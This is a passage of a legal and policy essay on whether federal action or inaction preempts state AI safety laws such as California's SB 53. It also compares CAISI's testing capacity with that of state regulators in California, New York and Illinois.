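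A future federal decision not to regulate would have much more power to block state laws if Congress first gave an agency authority over the question. Suppose Congress let the commerce secretary require tests of whether AI models can help someone make pathogens. After a study, the secretary decides that developers should not run one kind of test, because the results could teach someone to make a weapon. If California then required that test, a court might well strike down the requirement, even without an express preemption clause. California would have a much better chance if the secretary had made no decision about the test because the money to study it had run out.

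### What Congress meant by rejecting the moratorium

Hung reads the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025 as "a clear rejection" that preserved the states' role. On this reading, senators knew that state regulation would continue and chose to allow it.

The vote is weaker evidence of consent than its margin suggests. The House had passed the budget bill with the moratorium in May, by 215 votes to 214, and later accepted the Senate's version without it. Senators opposed the moratorium for different reasons, and one could vote against it and still want Congress to take over regulating catastrophic risk. Supporters of preemption renewed their push that November, which shows that they did not consider the question settled.

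Courts are also wary of treating a failed proposal as a decision by Congress. In a 1990 pension case, the Supreme Court said that congressional inaction usually supports "several equally tenable inferences", including that existing law already does what the proposal would have done. An opponent of SB 53 could argue that Congress saw no need to preempt laws that the Constitution already forbids, though nothing in the public debate suggests that many senators thought so.

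Under the dormant Commerce Clause, Congress can consent to state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much, but the Court has required that consent to be "unmistakably clear". A vote to delete a moratorium does not meet that standard. In *Barclays*, the Court was more flexible about foreign commerce, accepting that Congress may "more passively indicate" that it tolerates a state practice, for example by failing to pass bills against it. The AI votes could therefore give California some help if someone claimed that SB 53 disrupted foreign trade.

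In court, it is safer to read Congress's silence as a mere failure to agree. That reading is enough for the states, because they do not need Congress's permission to use the police power and can keep their laws even if they lose the argument about consent. Hung's reading is more useful in politics, because the vote is good evidence that few senators would defend a broad ban on state rules that came with almost no federal rules.

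### Can a company's promise displace a state duty?

The White House accord cannot by itself excuse a company from state law, because it is neither a federal statute nor a treaty. In *Garamendi*, the Court let a presidential agreement displace a state law, but that agreement was a settlement with a foreign government, while the accord is with American companies.

SB 53's clause on federal contracts gives companies a little more room to avoid the law's requirements. The accord is unlikely to trigger the clause, because the accord reads as a statement of what companies should do and does not forbid anything SB 53 requires. A CAISI testing agreement might be more likely to trigger it. If the agreement required a developer to keep federal test results secret, the developer could argue that it need not describe them in its published risk summary, though it would still have to describe its own tests.

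The accord also cannot serve as the federal substitute that SB 53 allows for incident reporting, because its audit reports go to the board and it does not require companies to report incidents to the government.

Earlier promises by AI companies had no effect on states' power to regulate either. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models before release. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. When California debated SB 1047 the next year, the commitments gave the companies no legal argument against it.

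A public promise can create legal duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deceptive, and state attorneys general have similar powers under consumer-protection law. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was monitoring its models but had hired none, a state could sue. The state would have a harder case if the company had hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not define a good audit.

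The accord may also make state laws easier to defend. Large developers that have hired auditors for the White House will find it harder to argue that the Illinois audits impose an unreasonable burden. They might be able to use the same firm for both audits if it met the state's independence rules.

### Federal and state capacity

Bullock thinks the federal government at its worst has far more capacity for complex interstate regulation than the Illinois government at its best. That may well be true of the federal government as a whole, but the office that tests frontier models is small.

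| Body | Resources | Power over developers | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15 million a year | None to compel tests or changes | Works with defense and intelligence agencies |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | More than 1,000 employees, mostly for disasters | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general enforces the law | Some clearances through a threat-assessment center |
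| New York's Department of Financial Services | More than 1,000 employees, mostly for finance; AI developers help pay for its new office | Receives reports and can write some rules | Confidential company reports; no special access to intelligence |
| Illinois's audit scheme | Companies pay their own auditors from 2028 | Annual audits, but no explicit power to set audit standards | Auditors see unredacted company documents |

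The staff totals for California and New York are a poor measure of AI expertise. Most of those employees plan for wildfires or supervise banks, and few would know how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. CAISI is more specialized but has little money. If each expert cost $300,000 a year in pay and overhead, its whole budget would cover 50 people, with nothing left for computers. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

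Federal agencies have a much clearer advantage in access to secrets. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on AI and national security with the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. Under the June order, the NSA runs the classified assessments. The federal government does give security clearances to some state officials, including staff at regional centers that share information about threats. California's emergency office helps run one of these centers. The clearances usually stop at the "secret" level, and officials who hold them still see only what federal agencies decide to share.

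Resources also do not guarantee a competent response. Bullock writes that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards apparently caught the government by surprise, and expects the executive branch to keep handling such dangers case by case unless Congress legislates. This supports building federal capacity, but it does not show that the country would be safer if California stopped collecting incident reports in the meantime.

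Supporters of the state laws can reply that disclosure duties need little capacity. A single lawyer can check whether a company has published a safety framework, explained a change within 30 days or reported an incident on time. Researchers, journalists and rival companies do much of the reading for free, and can compare frameworks and point out what is missing. Bullock knows that xAI's framework is cursory because the law made the company publish it. Bullock also approves of SB 53's light touch, and so mostly objects to relying on such laws for the harder work.

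The reply is convincing about deadlines and missing documents, but less convincing about whether a document is true. Suppose a company writes that its model gives novices almost no help with pathogens. California can confirm that the company made the statement, but to judge whether the tests behind it were sound, the state would need biologists, access to the model and perhaps classified information about what attackers already know. A whistleblower might reveal that the company hid a bad result, but probably wouldn't expose a weak test that everyone involved sincerely trusted.

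The state can hire outside experts after something goes wrong, as attorneys general do in lawsuits over drugs and pollution. It is much harder to hire them for every new model and for the confidential summaries of internal risks, which arrive every three months. New York may manage better than California because it can charge developers for the cost of its office, but it would still have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

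CAISI or the NSA could fill part of this gap by telling state officials when a federal test contradicts a company's published claims. The June order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention states.
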